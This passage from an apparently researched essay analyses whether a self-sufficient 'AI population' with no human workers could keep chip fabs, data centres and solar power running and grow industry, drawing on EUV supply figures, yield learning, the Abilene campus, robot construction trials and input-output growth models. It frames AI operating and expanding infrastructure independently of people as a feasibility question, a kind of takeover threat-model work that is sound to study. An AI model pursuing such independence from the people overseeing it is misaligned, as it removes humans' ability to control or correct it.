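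One reason is yield learning. Yield is the share of chips that work, and it usually starts low when a fab introduces a new process. Engineers run wafers, test them, trace the faults, change the settings and run more wafers. A change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, and simulations don't fully capture how the steps affect each other. Some faults appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. For the most advanced processes, this learning has usually taken one to two years. AI could analyse the faults faster, but it would still have to wait for the fab to make each batch of wafers.

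Yield matters most for large chips, and AI processors are among the largest. If defects land at random, the share of chips with no defect is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of phone-sized chips of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 45% of AI chips of 8 square centimetres. If engineers halve the number of defects, the AI chips' yield rises to 67%, and the fab makes almost 50% more working AI chips with the same machines.

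Waiting for wafers limits yield learning less than the length of each run suggests. If a run takes three months, a fab can complete only eight in a row in two years. But it can try different settings on many wafers at once and inspect them between steps, so better analysis could reduce the number of runs needed. A new fab that copies an existing process also starts with most of what the original fab learned. Yield learning therefore probably delays new generations of chips more than it delays increased production of current ones.

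The engineer's point about the supply of machines is stronger. ASML takes orders 12 to 18 months ahead, and its suppliers would have to expand too. The engineer would reconsider if ASML went from making 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's own plans would take it to about 110 a year, without any help from AGI. Suppose the world's fabs have 350 EUV machines at the end of 2026. Adding 85 in a year would increase the number of machines by 24%, and wafer output by more, since the new machines are faster than most of the old ones. Memory makers will take some of them, but a forecast of 14% growth already looks low for the most advanced chips.

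Other parts of the chain have grown much faster. TSMC's monthly capacity for the packaging that most AI chips use grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the figures Epoch AI uses. Packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. If they had had all of those wafers, and enough packaging and memory to match, they could have made about eight times as many chips. The number of AI chips could therefore grow much faster than the number of fabs for years, by taking wafers from phones and laptops.

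The last reason is that some things take time. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some of its faults show. These waits explain only months of the three to five years it takes to build a fab. The engineer also relies on an estimate that the lead time of AI projects grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that companies also have a financial reason to expand in steps, which is that they can stop before wasting too much money. An owner willing to risk that money could build faster.

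Skilled workers may matter more than the engineer thinks. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of these workers will limit how fast chip production can grow over the next decade. They expect manufacturing capacity to keep the total computing done by 2034 below about 10³⁶ operations. The engineer replies, in effect, that a technician can learn an entry-level job in 8 to 10 weeks. The industry representatives whom Karsten and Koslosky consulted were also less worried about technicians than about engineers and scientists with advanced degrees. AGI could do much of the work of people with those degrees, so if they are the real shortage, AGI would help more than the engineer's estimate allows.

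The estimate is probably too low for AI chips, though a shortage of lithography machines could keep it close to right for the first year or two. It also applies only to fabs with human technicians. The engineer expects humanoids to raise a fab's output by less than 1% because those technicians already keep the machines running. A self-sufficient AI population would have no human technicians, so all of its fabs' output would depend on robots.

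### Would chips hold back everything else?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, raised a related worry with Binder. He had thought that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's machines and factories. He doesn't expect this difficulty to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more of themselves, but he thought Binder should look at it more closely.

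Binder doubts that chips would be the obstacle, because they are a small part of what a growing economy needs. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates what an automated economy would produce if it grew as fast as today's methods allow. Electronics would rise from 1.1% of output to 6.4%, and data centres would account for only 0.5%. If computing and robots both cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories ran around the clock, the economy would take 18 months to double instead of 11. He told Greenblatt that an economy could make up for long construction times by building more fabs at once.

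Greenblatt answered that this depends on whether money can overcome long lead times in such a large and complicated industry. That is hard because faster growth requires building many more fabs at once. If fabs take three years to build and capacity grows by 14% a year, the fabs under construction at any time amount to about half of existing capacity. If capacity doubles every year, they amount to seven times existing capacity, and ASML would have to be many times its present size to supply their lithography machines. If fabs took 18 months to build, the same growth would require 1.8 times existing capacity to be under construction.

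Binder's model can't settle this because it uses one average delay for all equipment, so in the model an EUV machine arrives as quickly as a truck. He acknowledged that a larger sector could hide a problem with chips and that he hadn't studied this in detail. He also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain to do the same work. If it needed a thousand times as much, he said, growth could be much slower, though he expects costs to fall quickly enough that the slowdown wouldn't last.

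Chips probably wouldn't stop the first doubling or two, because AI could take over advanced wafers that now go into consumer products. Motor controllers, sensors and power supplies can also use older chips, which are made without EUV machines. Greenblatt's worry about chips becomes more serious after that, and he himself suggested they might become the limit at the fourth doubling rather than the first.

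### Replacing worn-out chips takes one machine of each kind

An AI population that only stayed the same size would need far fewer chips. Suppose it has a million accelerators and loses 9% of them a year, the higher of the two rates from Meta's logs. It would have to make 90,000 replacements a year. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of 8 square centimetres, so if half of them work, 3,000 wafers are enough. If each wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, one machine processing 220 wafers an hour would finish the year's work in about 11 days.

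Memory chips would add to this, but the AI population would still need only one or two of the hundreds of EUV machines people would leave behind. It could take the others apart for mirrors, lasers and pumps, so by this measure ASML's yearly output hardly matters.

A fab can't shrink in proportion to its output, because it needs at least one of every kind of machine whether it makes 3,000 wafers a year or 300,000. It also needs the same kinds of gases, polishing fluids and ultrapure water. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) points out that chipmakers rely on thousands of companies across several continents for machines, materials and services, and that no large chipmaker makes everything itself. Stockpiles would help with some of these supplies, but photoresist usually keeps for only about a year, so an AI population would soon need a chemical industry that could make it.

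### Older, simpler chips

An older process would remove some of the hardest items from that list. Chipmakers name each generation by a length, such as 3 nanometres, though the number no longer matches the size of any particular feature. The 12-nanometre generation and earlier ones don't need EUV. They use deep ultraviolet light, which passes through ordinary lenses, and fabs have many more deep ultraviolet machines than EUV machines. ASML alone can make around 130 of the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines in 2026.

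*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates how the same circuit would perform if made with different generations of chip process. The figures below come from those estimates and are relative to a 3-nanometre process.

| Process | Power | Area | Switching delay | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 3.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 12 nm | 2.3 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
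| 7 nm | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 nm | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A 12-nanometre circuit takes up seven times as much silicon as a 3-nanometre one and switches less than half as fast. But according to the article's calculations, moving a large AI chip from 12 to 3 nanometres makes language models run at most 2.9 times faster, and moving from 7 to 3 nanometres makes them run only 1.45 times faster.

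The gain is small because the processor spends part of its time waiting for memory. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the 12-nanometre chip, with 64 seconds for arithmetic, 26 for moving data to and from memory, and 10 for other delays. The 3-nanometre chip does the arithmetic up to 14.5 times faster, in 4.4 seconds, and cuts the other delays to about 4. Moving the data still takes 26 seconds because both chips use the same memory, so the whole task takes about 34 seconds.

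The result depends heavily on that split. If arithmetic took 90 of the 100 seconds and memory the other 10, the newer chip would be about six times faster. The comparison also assumes that the older chip has modern high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make too. If an AI population needed that memory, it would still face a difficult manufacturing problem after giving up advanced processors.

Better design could make up for some of the loss. In the article's simulations, a 12-nanometre chip designed specifically for AI work outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. The same design would run even faster on a newer process, but the results suggest that an AI population could run today's kinds of models on chips made without an EUV machine. The main drawback would be higher electricity use. If the chips used 2.3 times as much power for the same work, a data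 centre that ran on 5 square kilometres of solar panels would need more than 11.

Even an older type of fab is hard to build and run. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most of the chips in short supply were older types, yet manufacturers built few new fabs for them. *Nanomodular Electronics* gives three reasons: such a fab takes years to start up, demand for its chips rises and falls, and it has to run near full capacity to repay its cost. An AI population wouldn't care about repaying the cost, but it would still need years and experience to get a fab running.

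### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of that experience is tacit knowledge that engineers and technicians have never written down. AI Impacts describes it as "local and illegible" and says people pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy it. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't automatically have these skills, just as most people with working hands couldn't repair a lithography machine.

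In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that the textbooks don't cover, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

Cotra replies that AI systems will already have acquired this knowledge through training on the job, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that they may become such good learners that they can manage without it. They would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

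Lee questions whether automating fabs would bring much profit. He says most routine work in a fab is probably automated already, so replacing the remaining people would save their wages without making the fab run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the obstacle to building them is expertise that is hard to move from Taiwan to places such as the United States.

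TSMC's fabs in Arizona are the best test so far of how well this expertise transfers to a new location. Karsten and Koslosky cite reports that major projects in Arizona and Ohio fell behind schedule and went over budget because of a shortage of skilled workers, particularly electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience. New engineers from outside the industry typically need another one to two years of training. TSMC brought many experienced workers over from Taiwan. According to a TSMC executive, by late 2024 early production in Arizona had a yield about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan.

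So the knowledge can spread overseas in a few years if people who have it go too. That fits Lee's view that the knowledge is in people's heads, but it also suggests that newcomers can learn it fairly quickly from someone who knows it. The Arizona case provides no evidence on whether they could learn it from the machines and records alone.

Cotra's first reply seems right for common problems. Fabs record enormous amounts of data, and engineers like the one at Samsung already train AI models on it. Rare faults are harder to learn, because a fault that occurs once in ten years leaves few examples. Companies also guard their data, so an AI trained to run TSMC's fabs might have little data on how Zeiss polishes a mirror.

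An AI population would have to fill those gaps by trial and error, and it would be in a better position to do so than a company. It would need only about 3,000 good wafers a year and could tolerate ruining many times that number while it learned. It would also have time, since some of its old chips could keep working for decades. A restart might succeed even if it took decades, provided the robots and power supply lasted that long and the AI didn't break machines it couldn't replace.

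Without waiting for better robots, a company could test how much AI knows about running a fab. It could staff one production line with technicians who had never worked in a fab, let an AI direct them through headsets, and keep experienced engineers out of the building. If yield and downtime stayed close to normal for a year, including after serious breakdowns, the AI would have most of the knowledge needed to run that line. The test would have to include repairs that ASML's staff now do. The same test at Zeiss, TRUMPF and a photoresist factory would show whether the AI could also keep the fab supplied.

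## Building power plants and data centres

New chips need a building with electricity and cooling to run. Building a large data centre still takes thousands of people, and the most advanced construction robots mostly place solar panels. Solar panels and batteries would probably be the best power source for an AI population building without people, although companies that build their own power plants for AI today mostly choose gas.

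### One campus in Texas

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, runs AI models for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews began clearing the land at the end of May 2024. The first of the eight buildings was fully running 16 months later, and the last two probably started up around the beginning of November 2026, 29 months after clearing began. The computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts. According to McNevin's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, the whole campus has a planned capacity of 1,200 megawatts, which also has to cover cooling.

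Crusoe, the developer, said in late 2025 that 7,000 electricians, builders and other skilled workers came to the site every day. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* that the electrical contractor, Rosendin, had about 1,800 workers there at its peak. Rosendin brought in people from all over the United States to find enough workers.

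| Job | What it involves | Who usually does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Site work | Levelling land, digging trenches, pouring foundations | People driving machines |
| Structure | Putting up the frame, walls and roof | Crews with cranes |
| Electrical | Installing transformers, switches, backup batteries and cables | Electricians |
| Cooling | Installing chillers, pumps and pipes | Pipefitters and mechanics |
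| Server assembly | Fitting chips, boards, cables and cooling plates into racks | Factory workers and machines, with a few humanoids |
| Installation | Moving racks into place and connecting power, coolant and data | Technicians |
| Commissioning | Testing each system, then all of them together | Engineers and technicians, with software |

Installation can be quick because the racks arrive assembled. Epoch AI thinks three months was long enough to fill the first building with about 50,000 AI chips. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 700 racks, or roughly eight a day.

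Replacing the workforce would take about 4,400 robots if they worked 120 hours a week at a third of human speed. This estimate assumes that an average of 3,500 people worked 50 hours a week for the full 29 months, or about 22 million hours in total, and that the robots would take the same 29 months. Factories made 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so making robots skilled enough is a harder problem than making enough of them.

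Moving work off the site would make construction easier to automate, since robots do better in factories. Rosendin's subsidiary built 60% of the electrical infrastructure for the Abilene data centre as modules in a factory, which greatly reduced the labour needed there. But someone still has to connect the modules on site, and these connections are some of the most delicate work.

### What machines can do on site

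Driverless earthmovers are much less common on building sites than in mines. Companies such as Built Robotics and Bedrock Robotics add sensors and computers to ordinary excavators so the machines can dig without a driver. Unlike a mine's haul roads, a building site changes every day and has many crews working close together. There would be less danger with no people on the site, but the machines would still have to avoid each other.

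Robots do even less inside finished data centres. Robotic arms have fetched backup tapes for decades, which is fairly easy because every cartridge has the same shape and its own slot. AI servers have cables and coolant hoses in tight spaces, so finding and replacing a leaking hose is much harder than plugging in a connector on a test bench.

Solar farms suit robots better, since they need the same few movements repeated millions of times. At the Bellefield solar complex in California, four robots helped install 100 megawatts of panels. Maximo (2026), the company that makes them, reports that each robot could place more than one panel a minute. Crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. If a robot places 60 panels an hour, that works out to two or three people per robot. In PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026), a Maximo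 executive says most earlier trials used perhaps one robot and installed at most about 1,000 panels.

Terabase, another American company, sets up a small factory at the solar farm. pv magazine's *Terabase Energy advances automated PV construction with robotics, AI tools* (2026) describes how the latest version, Terafab V2, joins panels to steel tubes, inspects them and loads them onto driverless rovers. In ideal conditions, a line running without stops could install 20 megawatts a week. But workers still unload the rovers and mount the panels by hand, a step that Terabase plans to automate in 2027. The rovers aren't fully autonomous yet, according to PV Tech's *Terabase completes testing of Terafab V2, technology 'ready' for commercial sales*.

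Other companies are starting to use or sell such machines. In November 2026, the Spanish power producer Matrix Renewables was using Terafab V2 on part of a 457-megawatt solar project in Texas, according to *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026). Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026) reports that TrinaTracker, owned by the solar manufacturer Trinasolar, has launched one robot to install panels and another for upkeep.

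Besides placing the panels, the builders of a solar farm have to drive steel posts into the ground, lay cables, and connect the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Built Robotics makes a machine that drives the posts, but people still do most of the wiring.

### Humanoids building AI servers in Houston

Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is Nvidia's biggest maker of AI servers. In October 2025 it announced that humanoid robots would help build the servers at its plant in Houston, Texas. Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025) gives the first quarter of 2026 as the target for deploying the robots.

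Foxconn's humanoid robots in Houston seem to have started slightly late and in very small numbers. A Foxconn engineer said fewer than ten would start work on one production line in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). The robots have wheels instead of legs, and simple grippers instead of hands. At a trade show, they moved parts, tightened screws and handled materials. The engineer had no timeline for harder tasks.

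By the end of October, Foxconn had more than ten humanoid robots at its Texas sites, according to Reuters' *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). It had also introduced two new models, one of which can bend at the waist to assemble parts and load machines. Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston alone, so people and conventional machines must still be doing nearly all the work.

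Foxconn is also trying other kinds of robot. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that a general-purpose AI model from the startup Skild AI will control robots on the Houston lines. Engineers have to do a lot of work to adapt an ordinary industrial robot to a new task. According to Fortune (2025), human labour is still often the better choice for manufacturers that need flexibility.

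AI servers change so often that the machines making them need a lot of flexibility. Nvidia planned to follow its Blackwell chips with a new generation in 2026, an improved version in 2027 and another generation in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. An AI population could avoid these changes by making the same server for decades. It could then rely more on fixed machines that each do one step, and would need humanoid robots mainly for repairs.

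### Gas, nuclear or solar

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would supply data centres directly. It estimates that renewables will provide less than 20% of the energy from current proposals for direct supply by 2032. Gas is attractive because it works day and night and needs little land. Oracle, which owns the chips at the Abilene campus, has described the 350-megawatt gas plant there as a backup for the grid. A neighbouring expansion for Microsoft will have a 900-megawatt power plant, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

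The most efficient gas plants use a combined cycle, in which waste heat from a gas turbine drives a second turbine. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that waits for these turbines have reached seven years, partly because the three main manufacturers didn't plan to expand production much. Crusoe instead bought smaller turbines based on jet engines. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the plant took 13 months to build.

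Buyers often wait years for a large transformer, though Binder estimates that making one takes about three months. An AI population wouldn't have to queue behind other customers, but it would have to run the factory itself.

| | Solar with batteries | Gas | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build time | Months, with enough robots | 13 months in Abilene | Usually 5 to 10 years or more |
| Hardest parts to make | Solar cells, battery cells, power electronics | Turbine blades that survive extreme heat | Reactor vessel, pumps, safety systems |
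| Fuel supply | None | Wells, treatment plants and pipelines | Mining, enrichment and fuel fabrication |
| Upkeep | Cleaning, replacing inverters and ageing batteries | Regular replacement of hot turbine parts | Refuelling, work in radioactive areas |

All three normally also need transformers, which contain special steel, tightly wound copper or aluminium, and insulation that must stay dry. Even a solar farm next to a data centre would probably need some, though it could avoid long power lines and the largest transformers.

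The biggest problem with gas plants is supplying the fuel. A 1-gigawatt plant that is 38% efficient would burn about 6 million cubic metres of gas a day, so the wells, compressors and pipelines would all have to keep working. A nuclear reactor with the same output needs only about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, so a warehouse could hold enough for decades. But making more fuel would take a specialised industry, and building the reactor would take years.

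Solar also tolerates mistakes better. If a robot cracks a panel, only that panel is wasted, while a badly fitted blade can wreck a whole turbine. If part of a solar farm fails, the rest can keep running until robots fix the fault. For a builder with clumsy robots and no outside help, solar's advantages probably outweigh the large area and the batteries it needs.

### How long a power plant takes to repay its cost

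One drawback of solar is that industry has to use a lot of energy to build the panels before they produce any. Binder measures this with a *payback time*, which is how long a plant takes to produce as much output as went into building it. For example, if building a solar farm takes 16 gigawatt-hours of electricity and the farm produces 10 a year, its payback time is 1.6 years. The calculation includes the electricity that every supplier in the chain uses, back to the mines.

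Binder calculates payback times from 2017 data on the American economy. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, factories run around the clock, and nobody builds offices or other things that only people need.

| Industry | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Electricity from solar farms, with other industries also running on electricity | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| Electricity from the 2017 mix of power plants | 30 days |
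| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Computing | 10 days |

Each industry's figure is the time it takes to produce as much of its own product as was used to build it, so some comparisons are misleading. The figure for 2017 power plants is low partly because many factories burned fuel for heat, which doesn't count as electricity. In the solar case, those factories use electricity instead, so a new solar farm must generate more to replace what was used to build it. Computing has the shortest time because making computers uses relatively little computing, even though a chip factory takes years to build.

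Binder thinks a different design could greatly shorten the time solar equipment takes to generate the energy used to make it. Most of the material in a modern panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. His alternative is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that machines would unroll and staple to the ground. It would last one year and use batteries made mostly of iron. The film would generate the energy used to make it and the batteries in about 4 days if the power were used nearby, or 10 days with a 1,000-kilometre power line.

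Those figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories, and they depend on unproven technology. The film uses two layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light well even when very thin, and nobody yet makes such cells on a large scale. Binder's design also requires the catalyst in the batteries to last a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

A short energy payback time matters most if the AI population is growing. If the population stayed the same size, ordinary panels would work nearly as well as the film. Panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them and last 25 years use 4% of their lifetime output to replace themselves. The film would use about 3% with the long power line, but robots would have to lay the whole field again every year.

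### Powering a 1-gigawatt data centre with sunlight

A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt day and night, including cooling, would need about 33 square kilometres of ordinary solar panels if each square metre averages 30 watts over the year, as in the salvage example. Losing 10% of the energy that passes through the batteries raises this to about 35.5 square kilometres. The gaps between rows could double or triple the land required.

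A large panel covers about 2.7 square metres and produces up to 600 watts in full sun, so the farm would need about 13 million of them. Their combined peak output would be nearly 8 gigawatts. A 14-hour night would require 14 gigawatt-hours of storage, or about 2,800 batteries the size of shipping containers, each holding 5 megawatt-hours.

The table gives the time needed to place the panels, assuming that the machines never stop.

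| Machines | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Maximo robot | 1 panel a minute | 25 years |
| 4 Maximo robots | 4 panels a minute | 6 years |
| 100 Maximo robots | 100 panels a minute | 3 months |
| 10 Terafab lines | 200 megawatts a week | 9 months |

Terabase expects to have ten Terafab factories available in the second quarter of 2027. Breakdowns, bad weather and moving between rows would slow both Terafab and Maximo, and both still need people. At Maximo's best rate of 24 panels per person per hour, crews would need about 550,000 person-hours to place about 13 million panels. Even so, placing the panels could take much less time than the 29 months it took to build the Abilene campus.

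Winter and clouds would be a bigger problem. Thirty watts is a yearly average, and far from the equator, winter output could be less than half that. A completely dark day would require another 10 gigawatt-hours of storage beyond the 14 needed for the night. An AI population could build more panels and batteries, but it could also run fewer chips when there was less sun, which companies with paying customers have more reason to avoid.

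### Bad connections, leaks and weather

A new data centre has a very large number of cable ends, plugs and pipe joints to connect. If there were a million, and robots got 98% of them right, which is about how often the best humanoids succeed at loading car parts, 20,000 connections would be bad. Even if robots got 99.99% right, there would be 100 bad connections.

A loose electrical connection can overheat and start a fire. A leaking joint can drip coolant onto servers, and dirt left in the pipes can block the narrow channels that cool the chips. Builders therefore test each system before relying on it. They also cut the power to check that the batteries take over and the pumps restart.

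This last stage can take a long time. Two of Abilene's buildings looked complete from above in late March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that they weren't operational until late May. Some of that time probably went on installing servers. AI could speed up the testing by checking thousands of sensor readings at once, but a robot would still have to reach any faulty joint and fix it.

Weather can also shut down a working site. Tom's Hardware reports that winter weather disrupted liquid cooling in Abilene and took several buildings offline for days. Terabase's chief executive says the company's outdoor factories on solar farms have to cope with hail, tornadoes, dust, ants, snakes and badgers.

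Building a solar farm would be a good test of whether robots can build without help. A company could deliver the parts for a 100-megawatt farm to the gate and keep everyone out until the robots had built it and run it for a year. For a data centre, the robots would have to fit out a hall, commission it and run it for a year. Testers could secretly add faults beforehand, such as a weak hose or a wrongly wired switch, to see whether the robots found and repaired them.

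Until someone runs such a test, hours of human work per megawatt would be a useful measure of progress. At Maximo's best rate, placing a megawatt of 600-watt panels takes about 70 hours of human work. If Terabase automates the mounting in 2027, that number could fall sharply, and most of the remaining work would be wiring, testing and repairs.

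## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

Robots that can build solar farms, data centres and chip factories could also build more robots, which could then build more of everything else. If machines did every job in industry, today's production methods would probably let output double every one to two years. The first doubling would take longer, perhaps four years, because today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services. By comparison, at the height of their industrial booms, South Korea's capital stock and China's electricity output were growing fast enough to double in a little over five years. The estimates for automated industry assume that machines can do every essential job, so they don't apply if machines can do only most of them.

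### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that the number of robots would double in roughly a year once robots did all the physical work, including making more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The estimate assumes today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking.

This figure comes from two calculations. One compares the value of what factories make in a year with the value of the factories themselves. For example, suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes $1.5 billion of goods a year. Of that $1.5 billion, $700 million is the value of materials and parts made by other factories, and $100 million goes to replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $700 million would pay for seven-tenths of a new factory each year. New factories help build the next ones, so the number of factories grows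 exponentially at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.7).

The other way is to compare what a robot earns with what it costs. The $30,000 robot in Binder's example earns $30 an hour, or about $263,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Robots couldn't multiply that fast, though, because each one also needs tools, machines and a building to work in. If those cost $230,000 per robot, the total would be $260,000, which the robot would take about a year to earn back. With all earnings reinvested, the number of robots would double in about eight months. Wages would also fall as robots became common, and at $15 an hour the doubling time would be 16 months.

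The figures in both examples are illustrative, and modest changes to them change the answer by a factor of two or more. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and in their more detailed discussion they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". They expect people to speed up the start by helping to make robots and by converting existing factories. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years. But those industries could buy steel, chips and electricity from a much larger economy that didn't have to grow at the same rate, whereas in a fully automated economy the suppliers would have to double too.

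Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Across many industries, costs halve with every one to ten doublings of output, and Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five for robots. When robots cost half as much to make, the same factories and workers can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. If costs halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. If the trend continued, the number of robots would eventually double in days or weeks, which would probably require very different kinds of machine.

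### Counting what every industry needs

These estimates treat industry as one big factory. Binder instead uses *input-output tables* to track what each industry needs from every other. The US government compiles these tables by asking businesses what they buy and from whom. For example, they record how much electricity and ore aluminium smelters bought. The latest detailed tables cover 2017.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. But American industry changed far less in those five years than it would if machines replaced all its workers.

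If every industry grows at the same steady rate, everything the economy makes has to go to one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Each industry's output per year | Tonnes of steel, or their value in dollars |
| *Ax* | Products that industries use up in making other products | Steel that goes into a truck |
| *Dx* | Replacements for equipment and buildings that wear out | A new truck for a mine that has scrapped one |
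| *B* | The stock of equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output | The trucks a mine needs to produce $1 of ore a year |
| *gBx* | Additions to that stock when the economy grows at rate *g* | Trucks for a new mine |

Binder is looking for the fastest possible growth, so he assumes that the economy reinvests everything and leaves people's consumption out of the equation. That assumption also suits an AI population with no people to feed. He adds robots and computing as two extra industries, and every other industry buys from them instead of hiring workers.

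The unknowns are *g* and the proportions in which the industries produce. A computer solves for both at once to find the highest rate at which all the industries can grow together, called the *von Neumann growth rate*. It is named after the mathematician who also worked out how a machine could copy itself. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives two conditions that together guarantee a solution. Every process must use at least one input, and every product the economy uses must come from at least one process.

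### An example with two industries

A model of an economy with only two industries is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose one industry makes machines and the other makes materials, including energy. Machines last for years, while materials get used up.

| To make $1 of output a year | Materials used | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Materials | $0.20 | $1.50 |

A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Let *m* be the yearly output of machines and *r* the yearly output of materials.

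All the materials go into making machines or more materials, so *r* = 0.4*m* + 0.2*r*. This gives *r* = 0.5*m*, so the economy makes $1 of materials for every $2 of machines.

The economy needs 0.5*m* + 1.5*r* machines, which equals 1.25*m*. New machines have to replace the tenth of the stock that wears out each year and increase the stock by a fraction *g*, so *m* = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.25*m*. Dividing both sides by 1.25*m* gives 0.8 = 0.1 + *g*, so *g* is 0.7 a year and the economy doubles in about a year.

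For example, the economy might make $200 billion of machines and $100 billion of materials a year. Machine makers use $80 billion of the materials, and materials producers use the other $20 billion. The two industries need a stock of $250 billion of machines, of which $25 billion wear out each year. After replacing those, the economy has $175 billion of new machines left to add, which is 70% of the stock.

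If miners have to work poorer ore, so that making materials takes twice as many machines, the stock rises from 1.25*m* to 2*m*, growth falls to 0.4 a year, and a doubling takes 21 months. If instead the machines lasted only two years on average because robots maintained them badly, half would wear out each year and growth would be 0.3 a year.

An AI population could maintain its size with a much less efficient industry than it would need to grow. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth reaches zero only when the economy needs 10*m* of machines, eight times as many as in the original example. So an industry could be very inefficient by today's standards and still replace everything that wears out, as long as it could make every kind of part.

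### What the American data give

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the full version of this calculation to 398 American industries, plus robots and computing. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
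| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and installing things | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output going to people | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

At a rate of 0.59 a year, the economy would double in 1.2 years. At 0.95, it would double in about nine months. The higher rate assumes that factories run every hour of the year, which no real factory does, so Binder expects the true figure to lie between the two. In the last row, people receive a large share of the output, so the row above it is more relevant to an AI population on its own.

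The result doesn't depend much on using American data. With less detailed tables and free labour, the calculation gives 0.54 for the United States and between 0.39 and 0.68 for 15 other rich countries. (Binder leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data look unreliable.)

The choice of energy source affects growth more than the choice of country. Binder finds that rising costs for metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, but quadrupling the size of the economy would use up most of the world's oil. Before allowing for construction delays, switching to solar power with batteries lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, and switching to nuclear lowers it to 0.50. Growth falls because an industry can't grow faster than its power supply can reproduce itself. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, solar's payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to about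 0.64 a year even if everything else is free.

Solar is probably also the easiest source for robots to build and run without human help, so an AI population might double every year and a half to two years at best. Doubling could take longer, because the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. Factories running all night would need about three times as much storage, or would have to stop at night.

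### Changing the methods

American companies chose their production methods when workers were expensive and loans were fairly cheap. A machine economy would use different methods, and Binder expects it to grow considerably faster as a result. He estimates a continuous growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

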